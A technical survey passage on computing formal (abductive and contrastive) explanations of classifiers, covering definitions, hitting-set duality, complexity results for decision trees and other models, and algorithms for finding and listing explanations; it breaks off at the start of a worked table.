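# Computing formal explanations of classifiers: where it becomes infeasible and where it takes polynomial time

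## Abductive and contrastive explanations, and the tasks they pose

A classifier is a function that takes the description of a case, such as a loan application or the pixels of an image, and returns one of a fixed list of classes. A formal explanation of a single prediction is a set of features of that case with a provable property. An *abductive explanation* (AXp) is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation* (CXp) is a set of features that can change the prediction if only they are allowed to vary. Both must be minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed from the set without losing this property. For a rejected loan application, an AXp might consist of the low income and the earlier default, if together they guarantee rejection whatever else the form contains. A CXp might consist of the earlier default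 alone, if the same application without it would have been approved.

The study of these explanations is called formal, or logic-based, explainability, and most of its difficulties are computational. The guarantee in an AXp covers every possible input. Thirty yes/no features already give more than a billion inputs, so checking them all is impractical, and whether a faster method exists depends on the kind of classifier and the question being asked. For a decision tree, finding an AXp takes a few passes over the tree. For neural networks in general, nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to be comparably fast. Even when one explanation is easy to find, listing them all can be infeasible, because a single prediction can have more explanations than any computer could print.

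### The two definitions

In the notation of *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), a classifier has a set of features $\mathcal{F} = \{1, \dots, m\}$, and feature $i$ takes its value from a domain $\mathcal{D}_i$. The feature space $\mathbb{F} = \mathcal{D}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{D}_m$ contains every possible input. The classification function $\kappa$ maps each point of $\mathbb{F}$ to a class and is not constant. An instance is a pair $(\mathbf{v}, c)$, where $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ is an input and $c = \kappa(\mathbf{v})$ is its class under the classifier. A *fixed* feature keeps its value from the instance, and a *free* feature may take any value in its domain.

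A set of features $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient for the prediction if

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{X}} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c .$$

This means that every input that agrees with the instance on $\mathcal{X}$ gets the same class. The *sufficiency check* tests whether this holds for a given set, and nearly every algorithm in this field runs it repeatedly. A set that passes is called a "weak AXp" because it may contain unnecessary features (the set of all features always passes). An AXp is a set that passes and has no proper subset that passes.

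A set $\mathcal{Y}$ is a weak CXp if

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin \mathcal{Y}} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c ,$$

so that with everything outside $\mathcal{Y}$ fixed, some choice of values inside $\mathcal{Y}$ leads to another class. A CXp is a weak CXp with no proper subset that is also one. The input that witnesses a CXp differs from the instance in every feature of the set, because a feature that kept its value could simply drop out. This brings CXps close to adversarial examples, small changes to an input that flip a model's answer. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the link for the case where one measures the size of a change by the number of features that differ.

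A set $\mathcal{Y}$ is a weak CXp exactly when the remaining features, $\mathcal{F} \setminus \mathcal{Y}$, fail the sufficiency check. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fixing more features cannot undo the guarantee. A weak CXp also remains one when features are added, since the prediction can still change when more features are free. To confirm that a sufficient set $\mathcal{X}$ is minimal, it is therefore enough to drop each feature on its own and repeat the check. This takes $|\mathcal{X}|$ checks, whereas testing every subset would take about $2^{|\mathcal{X}|}$.

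An explanation is minimal if removing any of its features leaves a set that is no longer an explanation. A different explanation of the same prediction may still have fewer features. A *smallest* explanation has the fewest features of any explanation of that prediction.

These definitions are limited because "any value in its domain" includes combinations that would never occur in practice, such as a twelve-year-old applicant with twenty years of employment. The guarantee covers every input, however unlikely, so an AXp may contain a feature that is needed only to exclude an absurd input. Marques-Silva lists handling such input constraints among the field's research topics.

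The best-known explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, give each feature a score instead. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on sampled inputs near the instance, and SHAP approximates Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide credit among players. Neither score comes with a guarantee over all inputs, and Marques-Silva objects that explanations of this kind can fit a different prediction just as well, which the definition of an AXp rules out.

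### Where the definitions come from

Two research groups defined the AXp independently. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) studied classifiers that compute the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold. They translated each classifier into a decision diagram that gives the same outputs, then computed the explanations from the diagram. They called the AXp a "PI-explanation", after *prime implicant*, the term in logic for a minimal combination of values that makes a formula true.

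In one experiment, they trained a classifier to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House by sixteen recorded votes. For one Republican whom it classified correctly, they found 30 explanations, the two shortest with nine votes each. Across all the classifier's decisions, they counted 506 explanations, with between nine and thirteen votes. All of these are minimal, yet each fixes more than half of the input.

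In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) started from abduction, the search for hypotheses that account for an observation. The model, written as a set of constraints, is the background theory, the prediction is the observation, and the instance's feature values are the available hypotheses. An explanation is then a minimal set of hypotheses that entails the prediction. They objected to translating the model into a diagram because the diagram can be exponentially large, so they kept the model as constraints and used a general-purpose solver for each sufficiency check. They tested this approach on neural networks.

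Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed the PI-explanation a "sufficient reason" and added the "complete reason", the disjunction of all sufficient reasons for a decision. In one of their examples, an admissions rule accepts applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of an earlier application, a high grade average, or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. His acceptance has two sufficient reasons, exam plus earlier application and exam plus work experience, and the complete reason joins them with an "or".

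The formal CXp followed the same year in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020), which paired the question "why this class?" with "why not another?".

Terminology has never settled, which can easily confuse a reader moving between papers. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, use "minimal sufficient reason" for what this report calls a smallest AXp. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call CXps "necessary reasons", a phrase Darwiche and Hirth had used for a decision's only sufficient reason. The concepts have been stable, though, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) and *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) still build on the same AXp and CXp. Work on the translation approach also continues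 in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026), which acknowledges that black-box methods can scale better but without any hard guarantee.

### Trees, graphs and diagrams

Decision trees are the easiest classifiers to use as examples. Each inner node tests one feature, each edge out of the node is labeled with one or more of that feature's values, and each leaf is labeled with a class. The tree classifies an input by following the matching edges from the root to a leaf. The edges out of a node must cover every value that can still occur there, without overlap, so each input reaches exactly one leaf.

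A *decision graph* generalizes a decision tree by allowing several edges to lead into the same node, so branches that continue in the same way can share their continuation. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*, use the term for a family that includes trees and decision diagrams. An *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD) is a decision graph over yes/no features in which every path tests features in a common order, each at most once.

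The following tree, the *two-pair tree*, is small enough to check by hand. It has four features with values 0 and 1, named $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, and two classes, A and B. The root tests $x_1$. These are all its paths:

| Tests along the path | Class |
|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0,\ y_1 = 1$ | A |
| $x_1 = 0,\ y_1 = 0$ | B |
| $x_1 = 1,\ x_2 = 1$ | A |
| $x_1 = 1,\ x_2 = 0,\ y_2 = 1$ | A |
| $x_1 = 1,\ x_2 = 0,\ y_2 = 0$ | B |

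(Merge the three A leaves into one and the two B leaves into one, and the result is an OBDD with the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$.)

The instance in which every feature is 1 follows the path $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and gets class A. Only two leaves give class B. Reaching the leaf at $x_1 = 0, y_1 = 0$ requires changing both $x_1$ and $y_1$, and reaching the leaf at $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0, y_2 = 0$ requires changing both $x_2$ and $y_2$. The CXps are therefore $\{x_1, y_1\}$ and $\{x_2, y_2\}$.

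An AXp has to block both routes to B. Fixing either $x_1$ or $y_1$ at 1 blocks one, and fixing either $x_2$ or $y_2$ at 1 blocks the other. The four AXps are therefore $\{x_1, x_2\}$, $\{x_1, y_2\}$, $\{y_1, x_2\}$ and $\{y_1, y_2\}$. The last is the least obvious. With $y_1 = y_2 = 1$ fixed, an input with $x_1 = 0$ gets A at the test of $y_1$. An input with $x_1 = 1$ gets A immediately if $x_2 = 1$, and otherwise gets A at the test of $y_2$. Both features are needed, because the input $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0, y_2 = 0$ gets B if $y_2$ is not fixed, and an input with $x_1 = 0, y_1 = 0$ gets B if $y_1$ is not fixed.

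The path that the instance follows through the tree never tests $y_1$ or $y_2$. Reading an explanation off that path gives "because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1", which is one correct AXp. But $\{y_1, y_2\}$ also guarantees class A. AXps depend only on the function that the tree computes, so the order of the tree's tests doesn't affect them.

### Hitting-set duality

Each of the four AXps contains a feature from each CXp. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. For every classifier and every instance, the AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and the CXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the AXps. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this in their 2020 paper using Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, where minimal conflicts and minimal repairs are related in the same way.

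A set $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient exactly when the features it leaves free cannot change the class, that is, when they contain no CXp. This holds exactly when every CXp has at least one feature in $\mathcal{X}$. So the sufficient sets are the hitting sets of the CXps, and the minimal ones are the AXps. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps.

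Explanations can differ in size, unlike those in the two-pair tree. Audemard and colleagues use a tree that recognises one genus of orchid by four features. For the instance with all four present, the AXps are $\{x_1, x_4\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$. Both are minimal, but only the first is smallest. The CXps are $\{x_4\}$, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$, and every AXp shares a feature with every CXp.

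By duality, a feature occurs in some AXp if and only if it occurs in some CXp. Removing a feature from an AXp leaves some CXp unhit, and that CXp must contain the feature. The converse follows by symmetry. Duality does not give a fast way to convert one list into the other, because if the CXps are $k$ disjoint pairs of features, there are $2^k$ AXps.

### Five tasks

"Computing explanations" can refer to five tasks, and much confusion about whether formal explanations are feasible comes from mixing them up. The table lists the tasks for AXps, with the answers for the all-ones instance of the two-pair tree and the complexity for decision trees in general.

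| Task | Question | Two-pair tree, all ones | Cost for decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Is this set an AXp? | $\{x_1, y_2\}$ is; $\{x_1, x_2, y_2\}$ is not | polynomial |
| Find one | Produce any AXp | for example $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | polynomial |
| Find a smallest | Produce an AXp of least size | any of the four | NP-hard |
| List all | Produce every AXp | four sets | the list can be exponentially long |
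| Feature membership | Does this feature occur in any AXp? | yes for all four features | polynomial |

On the same tree, the answer to a membership query can be no. For the instance $x_1 = y_1 = 0$, $x_2 = y_2 = 1$, which gets class B, the only AXp is $\{x_1, y_1\}$, so neither $x_2$ nor $y_2$ occurs in any explanation.

The last column shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty for a single type of model, the decision tree. A check is easy on a tree, because one only has to look for a leaf of another class whose path agrees with the fixed features. Finding one AXp reduces to a series of such checks. Huang and colleagues showed that feature membership is also polynomial for trees, and they cite a proof by Barceló and colleagues that a smallest AXp is hard to find. Audemard and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each proved that one can list every CXp of a decision-tree prediction in polynomial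 time, whereas the table gives listing every AXp as infeasible. The difficulty of a task also depends on the model. For a classifier written as a propositional formula in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of "ands"), Huang and colleagues place feature membership far above its level for trees, at what the next paragraphs call the second level.

### How complexity theory grades them

The class *P* contains the yes/no questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. One example is whether a given decision tree ever predicts class $c$, which an algorithm can answer by checking the leaves.

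*NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that one can verify in polynomial time. Whether a random forest (many trees that vote, with the majority deciding) ever predicts class $c$ is in NP, since any input that the forest assigns to $c$ is such a proof, but finding that input may be hard. Marques-Silva shows that the question is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, by encoding propositional satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment makes a formula true. For a formula made up of $n$ conditions that must all hold, build one tree per condition that votes 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and add $n - 1$ trees that always vote 0. The 1-votes win only if all $n$ conditions hold, so an algorithm that decides whether the forest ever outputs 1 also decides satisfiability. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless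 P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

In *coNP*, by contrast, every "no" answer has a short proof. Checking sufficiency is the standard example for any model that can be evaluated quickly. The single input $x_1 = 1, y_1 = 1, x_2 = 0, y_2 = 0$ refutes the claim that $\{x_1\}$ suffices for class A in the two-pair tree. But there may be no better way to confirm that a set does suffice than to search through all combinations of values of the free features.

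The *second level of the polynomial hierarchy* contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all responses, something holds?". Whether a prediction has an AXp with at most $k$ features is such a question, because it asks whether there is a set of at most $k$ features such that all inputs matching the original input on those features get class $c$. Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) class the search for a smallest AXp as hard for this level in general, whereas finding one minimal AXp takes only one solver call per feature. On a decision tree, the "for all" part can be checked in polynomial time, which leaves only the "is there" part, so the problem is in NP.

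These grades describe worst cases. SAT solvers, the programs that decide satisfiability, routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and Marques-Silva cites this record to argue that problems intractable in theory are hardly ever so in practice. But the record covers only the formulas people have given to solvers so far, so it doesn't show that solvers can handle the formulas a given large classifier produces.

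A list of explanations can be exponentially long, and no algorithm can print such a list in polynomial time. A listing algorithm can still run in *output-polynomial time*, meaning time polynomial in the size of the input plus the size of the full list. Darwiche and Ji give an output-polynomial algorithm for listing the smallest CXps of decision trees and graphs, among other models. For the same models, they find that computing even one smallest AXp is hard.

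*Polynomial delay* is a stricter requirement that puts a polynomial bound on the time before the first item and between each item and the next. For example, a program given $k$ disjoint pairs of features as the complete list of CXps can print the AXps by counting in binary, with each digit choosing one feature from a pair. Printing all $2^k$ AXps may take too long, but the wait for the next one is always short. An output-polynomial algorithm may instead print everything at the end of its run, leaving a user who stops it halfway with nothing.

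## Computing one explanation by repeated checks

The simplest way to find an AXp starts with every feature fixed at its value in the instance. The algorithm frees the features one at a time, in some order, and after each one runs the sufficiency check on the features that are still fixed. If the check passes, the feature stays free, and if it fails, the algorithm fixes the feature again. The features still fixed at the end form an AXp.

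On the two-pair tree, with the all-ones instance and the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, the run looks like this:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Sufficiency check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $y_1, x_2, y_2$ | passes | leave $x_1$ free |
| $y_1$ | $x_2, y_2$ | fails: $x_1 = y_1 = 0$ gives B | fix $y_1$ again |
| $x_2$ | $y_1, y_2$ | passes | leave $x_2$ free |
| $y_2$ | $y_1$ | fails: $x_1 = 1,\ x_2 = y_2 = 0$ gives B | fix $y_2$ again |

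The result is $\{y_1, y_2\}$, the AXp that avoids the instance's own path through the tree.

One pass over the features is enough, because a feature the algorithm keeps never becomes removable later. Suppose the algorithm kept feature $i$ because the fixed set without $i$ failed the check. The fixed set only shrinks from then on, so the final set without $i$ is a subset of the one that failed. Fixing more features never undoes a guarantee, so a subset of a failing set also fails, and $i$ is still needed. The algorithm therefore makes exactly $n$ checks for $n$ features. Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021) give the proof in this form in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, but the deletion algorithm is much older than formal explainability. Marques-Silva traces it to Leslie Valiant and notes that some authors find it implicit in nineteenth-century work.

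The same loop computes a CXp if fixed and free features exchange roles. It starts with every feature free. If no input gets another class, the classifier is constant and there is no CXp. Otherwise, the loop fixes the features one at a time at their values in the instance, and runs the ordinary sufficiency check on the fixed features each time. If the check fails, the feature stays fixed. If it succeeds, a change of class has become impossible, so the loop frees the feature again. With the same order on the two-pair tree, $x_1$ and $y_1$ stay fixed, since changing $x_2$ and $y_2$ still leads to B. Fixing either $x_2$ or $y_2$ as well would make B unreachable, so the result is $\{x_2, y_2\}$.

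The loop for an AXp can start from any sufficient set, and the loop for a CXp from any weak CXp, instead of from all the features. Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree with five features on which $\{3, 4, 5\}$ is sufficient. Starting from that set, the loop makes three checks, drops feature 4 and returns the AXp $\{3, 5\}$. The loop can also start from a heuristic explanation that passes the check, and it then removes the unnecessary features.

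### The order decides the result

If the order is reversed on the two-pair tree, the algorithm returns $\{x_1, x_2\}$ instead. The algorithm can produce any AXp if it tries the features outside that AXp first and the AXp's own features last. It frees all the outside features, because the AXp's features are still fixed, and then cannot free any of the AXp's features, because the AXp is minimal. A user who would rather not see a certain feature in the explanation can put it first in the order, and it will then appear only if every AXp contains it.

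The order in which the algorithm tries to drop features also affects the size of the AXp it returns. In the orchid tree of Audemard and colleagues, trying $x_1$ first leads to $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$, while trying $x_2$ and $x_3$ first leads to the smallest AXp, $\{x_1, x_4\}$. The difference can be much larger. Suppose a classifier returns class A if feature $a$ is 1 or if all of $b_1, \dots, b_{99}$ are 1, and every feature of the instance is 1. The AXps are $\{a\}$ and $\{b_1, \dots, b_{99}\}$. If the algorithm tries to drop $a$ first, it returns the AXp with 99 features instead of the one with a single feature.

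Guaranteeing a smallest AXp requires a different loop. Marques-Silva describes one that uses the counterexamples from failed checks. It keeps a collection of feature sets, empty at first, and repeatedly computes a smallest set of features that hits all of them. If that set passes the sufficiency check, it is a smallest AXp. If it fails, some input agrees with the instance on the set but gets another class. The features on which this input differs from the instance form a weak CXp, which every AXp must hit, so the algorithm adds it to the collection and tries again. The number of rounds can be exponential, and each round solves a minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

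### Fewer checks by binary search

The argument for a single pass relies on only one property of classifiers, that a sufficient set of fixed features stays sufficient when more features are fixed. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) treats the general problem of finding a minimal set with a property that passes from any set to its supersets. Finding a minimal contradictory subset of a set of logical formulas is another case of this problem, so algorithms for that task also work for explanations. One of them is QuickXplain, which splits the candidates into halves and searches them recursively. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020) presents it for any property of this kind.

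The reduction in checks is easiest to see in a simpler variant. It numbers the features from 1 to $n$ and finds the smallest $j$ for which features 1 to $j$ are sufficient. Binary search finds $j$ in about $\log_2 n$ checks, because adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. The variant keeps feature $j$, because features 1 to $j - 1$ are not sufficient without it, and drops every feature after $j$. It then searches features 1 to $j - 1$ in the same way, including the kept features in every check, and stops when the kept features are sufficient by themselves. For an AXp with $k$ features, this takes roughly $k \log_2 n$ checks, compared with $n$ for deletion.

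Binary search therefore needs fewer checks than deletion when the explanation is a small part of the input. With 1,000 features and an AXp of 10 features, it needs at most about 110 checks, while deletion needs 1,000. With an AXp of 500 features, it needs several thousand. It would also need more checks than deletion on the congressional-vote classifier of Shih and colleagues, whose explanations all fix more than half of the input. The number of checks is only a rough guide to running time, since a solver may finish one check immediately and spend hours on the next.

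### The cost of a check

If checking a set of features takes polynomial time, so does computing one explanation. Cooper and Marques-Silva prove the converse for any family of two-class classifiers that is *closed under fixing features*, meaning that fixing some inputs of a classifier in the family leaves a function that is also in the family. Linear classifiers are one example. Checking a set of features in such a family means fixing them and testing whether the remaining function is constant.

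For the converse, suppose that a fast algorithm finds AXps. To test whether a function is constant, pick any input, compute its class and ask for an AXp. If the function is constant, the empty set is sufficient, and since it is a subset of every other set it is the only AXp. If the function is not constant, the empty set fails. So the algorithm returns the empty set exactly when the function is constant. (Constant functions have to count as classifiers here, although the usual definition leaves them out.)

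Checking sufficiency is coNP-complete when the classifier may be any propositional formula or Boolean circuit. The check is in coNP because a single input that agrees with the instance on the fixed features but gets another class refutes sufficiency. It is coNP-hard because an algorithm for it could also decide whether a formula is true under every assignment, which is the standard coNP-complete problem. The first step is to evaluate the formula on one input, and if the result is false, the answer is no. If the result is true, the formula is true under every assignment exactly when the empty set is sufficient for that prediction. Finding one AXp then takes $n$ calls to a SAT solver, each testing whether some input agrees with the instance on the fixed features and gets another class.

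In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) base many of their hardness proofs on this link between explaining a model and deciding whether it puts all inputs in one class. For random forests, the check is hard because the voting trees can encode satisfiability. For neural networks, specialised programs called verifiers perform the check. On a decision graph, the check is a linear-time search, which is how Huang and colleagues obtain one AXp in polynomial time.

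For a single classifier, explanations of one class can be harder to check than explanations of the other. This happens with formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are an "or" of "ands". An explanation of a "false" prediction can be checked by reading through the "ands" and confirming that the fixed features violate each of them. Checking an explanation of a "true" prediction requires deciding whether the formula that remains after fixing those features is always true, which is coNP-complete.

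Cooper and Marques-Silva find a similar split among classifiers that compute a score $f(\mathbf{x})$ and accept when it exceeds a threshold $t$. A set of fixed features guarantees acceptance if the minimum of $f$ over the free features is above $t$, and rejection if the maximum is at most $t$. For *submodular* scores, in which, roughly, raising one feature adds less when the others are already high, the minimum can be computed in polynomial time over finite ordered domains, but the maximum cannot unless P = NP. A bank with such a score could explain its approvals quickly but might have no fast way to explain its refusals, which are the decisions people ask about. But for a given class, finding one AXp takes polynomial time exactly when finding one CXp does, because both loops run the same check.

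### When some inputs cannot occur

All these checks count impossible inputs too, such as the twelve-year-old with twenty years of employment. If $C(\mathbf{x})$ means that the input $\mathbf{x}$ is possible, the definition of a sufficient set becomes

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[C(\mathbf{x}) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{X}} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c ,$$

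and a CXp has to reach the other class through a possible input.

This changes which explanations exist. In an example from Cooper and Marques-Silva, doctors may prescribe a medicine to anyone who has the flu and is not pregnant. Bob is prescribed the medicine, and there are two AXps for this decision. The first is that he has the flu and is not pregnant, and the second is that he has the flu and is a man. The second includes a feature that is not in the rule, and it is valid only because men cannot be pregnant.

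The deletion algorithm still works, because fixing more features cannot undo this guarantee either, but the check can become much harder. Cooper and Marques-Silva show that explaining a prediction $c$ under constraints is the same as explaining, without constraints, a classifier altered to give class $c$ to every impossible input. The altered classifier can be far more complicated than the original. For example, a decision tree with a single test might return A if $z = 1$ and B if $z = 0$, where an input is possible only if $z = 1$ or some formula $\varphi$ holds for the other features. For an instance with $z = 1$, the empty set is sufficient exactly when no possible input has $z = 0$, that is, when $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable. The check is therefore coNP-hard even for a decision tree with one test.

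Under some constraints, computing an explanation still takes polynomial time. A constraint is *min-closed* if, whenever two inputs satisfy it, so does the input formed by taking the smaller of their two values for each feature. It is *max-closed* if the same holds for the larger values. "Years employed is at most age" is both. Cooper and Marques-Silva show that, when the score never falls as a feature rises and the domains are finite, acceptances can be explained in polynomial time under min-closed constraints and rejections under max-closed constraints. A lender with such a score could therefore rule out impossible employment histories and still explain either decision in polynomial time.

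Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, argue that dependencies between features can create many more explanations, so restricting the check to possible inputs is not enough. Suppose a classifier returns the value of feature 21, and the constraint is that feature 21 equals 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty features do. Without the constraint, the only AXp for the all-ones instance is feature 21 alone. The constraint adds 184,756 more, because any ten of the other features also guarantee the prediction.

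Their remedy is to compare explanations by *coverage*, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies, and to reject a sufficient set if another one covers everything it does and more. Here only feature 21 remains. This test is harder because it requires ruling out every rival, by finding either a possible input on which the rival fails or one that the original set covers and the rival does not. Cooper and Amgoud prove that the test is complete for the class of problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy that have the form "for every choice, is there a response?" Finding one such explanation takes at most $n$ of these tests.

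They also propose a faster check that uses only the $m$ inputs in a dataset. One check then takes time proportional to $mn$, and computing one minimal explanation takes time proportional to $mn^2$, even if the classifier is a black box. However, the explanation is guaranteed to hold only for inputs in the dataset, and an input outside it can fit explanations of different classes. If the data contain mice and eagles but no platypus, "it milks its young" may explain why a mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" may explain why an eagle is not, but a platypus does both.

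In many applications nobody can write the constraints down. For example, one would have to learn from data which grids of pixels are plausible photographs of a digit, so a second model, an out-of-distribution detector, is used to determine which inputs count. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) find that the harder of the two models tends to determine how hard it is to compute an explanation. Finding a minimal AXp for a decision tree takes polynomial time, but it becomes NP-hard when a neural network serves as the detector.

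The proof uses a small tree that gives one class to the instance and the other class to every other input. Any other input that the detector accepts therefore has a different class from the instance, so the only difficulty is finding such an input. Amir and colleagues determine the exact complexity of smallest explanations for free binary decision diagrams (decision graphs over yes/no features that test each feature at most once per path) and perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

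| Task | Classifier | No detector | Neural network as detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest CXp | free decision diagram | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest CXp | perceptron | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest AXp | free decision diagram | NP-complete | complete for the second level |
| Smallest AXp | perceptron | polynomial | complete for the second level |

These are worst cases, and the guarantee is only as good as the detector, which in practice approximates the real distribution.

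A simpler detector helps in some cases. If both models are decision trees, one can attach a copy of the detector below each leaf of the classifier and assign class $c$ to every path that the detector rejects. The result is an ordinary tree, no larger than about the product of the two sizes, so the usual check applies. Perceptrons cannot be combined this way. Amir and colleagues prove that finding a smallest CXp for a perceptron is NP-complete even when the detector is another perceptron. One can choose a classifier whose class changes only when a weighted sum is at least $T$, and a detector that accepts only inputs whose sum is at most $T$. Changing the class then means choosing numbers that add up to exactly $T$, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem.

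## Listing all explanations and why it becomes infeasible

Deletion returns one AXp, and it may return a different one if it goes through the features in a different order. An applicant who contests a refused loan may want to see every AXp, since one might rest on a low income and another on an earlier default. Sometimes the complete list is too long to print. Even when it is short, there may be no fast way to find the next explanation or to confirm that none is missing.

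### Small trees with very long lists

The two-pair tree extends to any number $k$ of pairs. If $x_i = 0$, the tree tests $y_i$ and returns class A if $y_i = 1$ and class B if $y_i = 0$. If $x_i = 1$, it tests $x_{i+1}$, or returns class A if $i = k$. This *k-pair tree* has $2k$ features, $2k$ tests and $2k + 1$ leaves, so it has $4k + 1$ nodes.

In the instance to be explained, every feature is 1. Only $k$ leaves give class B, and an input reaches the $i$-th of them if $x_i = y_i = 0$ and all earlier $x$ features are 1. Those earlier features are already 1 in the instance, so the CXps are the $k$ pairs $\{x_i, y_i\}$. By hitting-set duality, an AXp is a minimal set with at least one feature from each pair, so it contains exactly one from each. With two choices per pair, there are $2^k$ AXps, each with $k$ features. For $k = 20$, the tree has 81 nodes, 20 CXps and 1,048,576 AXps. Listing only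 the smallest AXps doesn't shorten the list, because they all have the same size.

Audemard and colleagues use almost the same tree to prove that a prediction can have exponentially many smallest AXps. Their tree ends in one extra feature that every AXp must contain, and with $n$ features the prediction has $2^{(n-1)/2}$ smallest AXps.

They also show that the tree need not be deep. Their other construction is a complete binary tree in which every inner node tests a different feature and every test in the bottom row has one leaf of each class. If an instance's values lead to class A at every bottom test, its AXps are of two kinds. The first kind fixes the root's feature and adds an AXp of the half that the instance enters. The second leaves the root's feature free and combines one AXp from each half. If each half has $s$ AXps, the whole tree therefore has $s^2 + s$. For trees of depth one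 to six, the counts are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The last tree has 63 features, but each path tests only six. For $n$ features, the number is at least $\lfloor (3/2)^{(n+1)/2} \rfloor$. Asking for the smallest AXps does help here, because only two of the 3,263,442 have six features and the rest have more.

Audemard and colleagues state this bound for every instance, but it does not always hold. Combining AXps from both halves works only if both halves give the instance's class. Suppose the root tests $x_1$, followed by $x_2$ if $x_1 = 0$ and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 1$, and the tree outputs the value of the second variable tested. The input $x_1 = 0, x_2 = 1, x_3 = 0$ has a single AXp, $\{x_1, x_2\}$, although the bound would require two. The exponential growth still holds for the instances described above.

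### Counts on trees learned from data

These trees were built to have many explanations, but trees learned from ordinary data have many too. Audemard and colleagues trained decision trees on 90 standard data sets and counted the AXps of up to a thousand predictions per data set. One image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 482,185,073,664 AXps under the learned tree. Printing them at a million per second would take five and a half days. Audemard and colleagues show two of these AXps side by side. They differ in many pixels, so a user who sees one learns little about the others.

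The table gives medians over the tested predictions for four of the data sets. The MNIST row is for trees that distinguish threes from eights.

| Data set | Average nodes per tree | CXps | Smallest AXps | All AXps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 1,230 | 13 | 2 | 16 |
| recidivism | 13,829 | 54 | 2 | 10,387 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 507 | 62 | 32 | 14,849,376 |
| lending loan | 2,610 | 157 | 3 | 459,258,918,095,775 |

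The size of a tree is a poor predictor of the number of AXps. The recidivism trees are 27 times as large as the MNIST trees, but their median prediction has about a thousandth as many AXps. Listing the AXps of the median loan prediction would take more than fourteen years at a million per second. The median number of CXps on the loan data set is 157, and the median number of smallest AXps is three.

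The way the experiment treats numeric features probably inflates some of these numbers. The learning program turns each numeric feature into several yes/no features, such as "income above 30,000" and "income above 35,000", and the lending-loan trees use 1,131 of these on average. Two AXps can then differ only in which income threshold they contain, though a person would regard them as the same explanation. Huang and colleagues warn that an algorithm has to treat the yes/no features that come from one original feature as a group, or its results will be unsound. It is unclear how far such grouping would reduce the counts, but the k-pair tree shows that the number of AXps can grow exponentially even when all the original features are yes/no.

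### Listing with a SAT solver

Someone who only needs a few dozen explanations could run the deletion algorithm repeatedly with different orders. But it may return the same AXp many times, and a long run of repeats doesn't prove that the list is complete. Huang and colleagues avoid both problems by adapting MARCO, a procedure for listing the minimal contradictory subsets of a set of constraints. Their algorithm lists AXps and CXps together and never repeats one.

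The algorithm keeps a formula with one yes/no variable per feature, which is true if the feature is fixed and false if it is free. At first the formula has no conditions. Each round then has these steps:

1. A SAT solver proposes a split of the features into fixed and free ones that satisfies every condition so far. If no such split exists, the algorithm stops.
2. The sufficiency check tests the fixed features.
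3. If the check passes, the fixed features contain an AXp, and the deletion loop extracts it. The algorithm adds the condition that at least one feature of this AXp must be free.
4. If the check fails, the free features contain a CXp, and the corresponding loop extracts it. The algorithm adds the condition that at least one feature of this CXp must be fixed.

On the two-pair tree with the all-ones instance, a run could look like this. (The solver may propose any split that satisfies the conditions, so other runs are possible.)

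| Call | Proposed fixed features | Check | Explanation found | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
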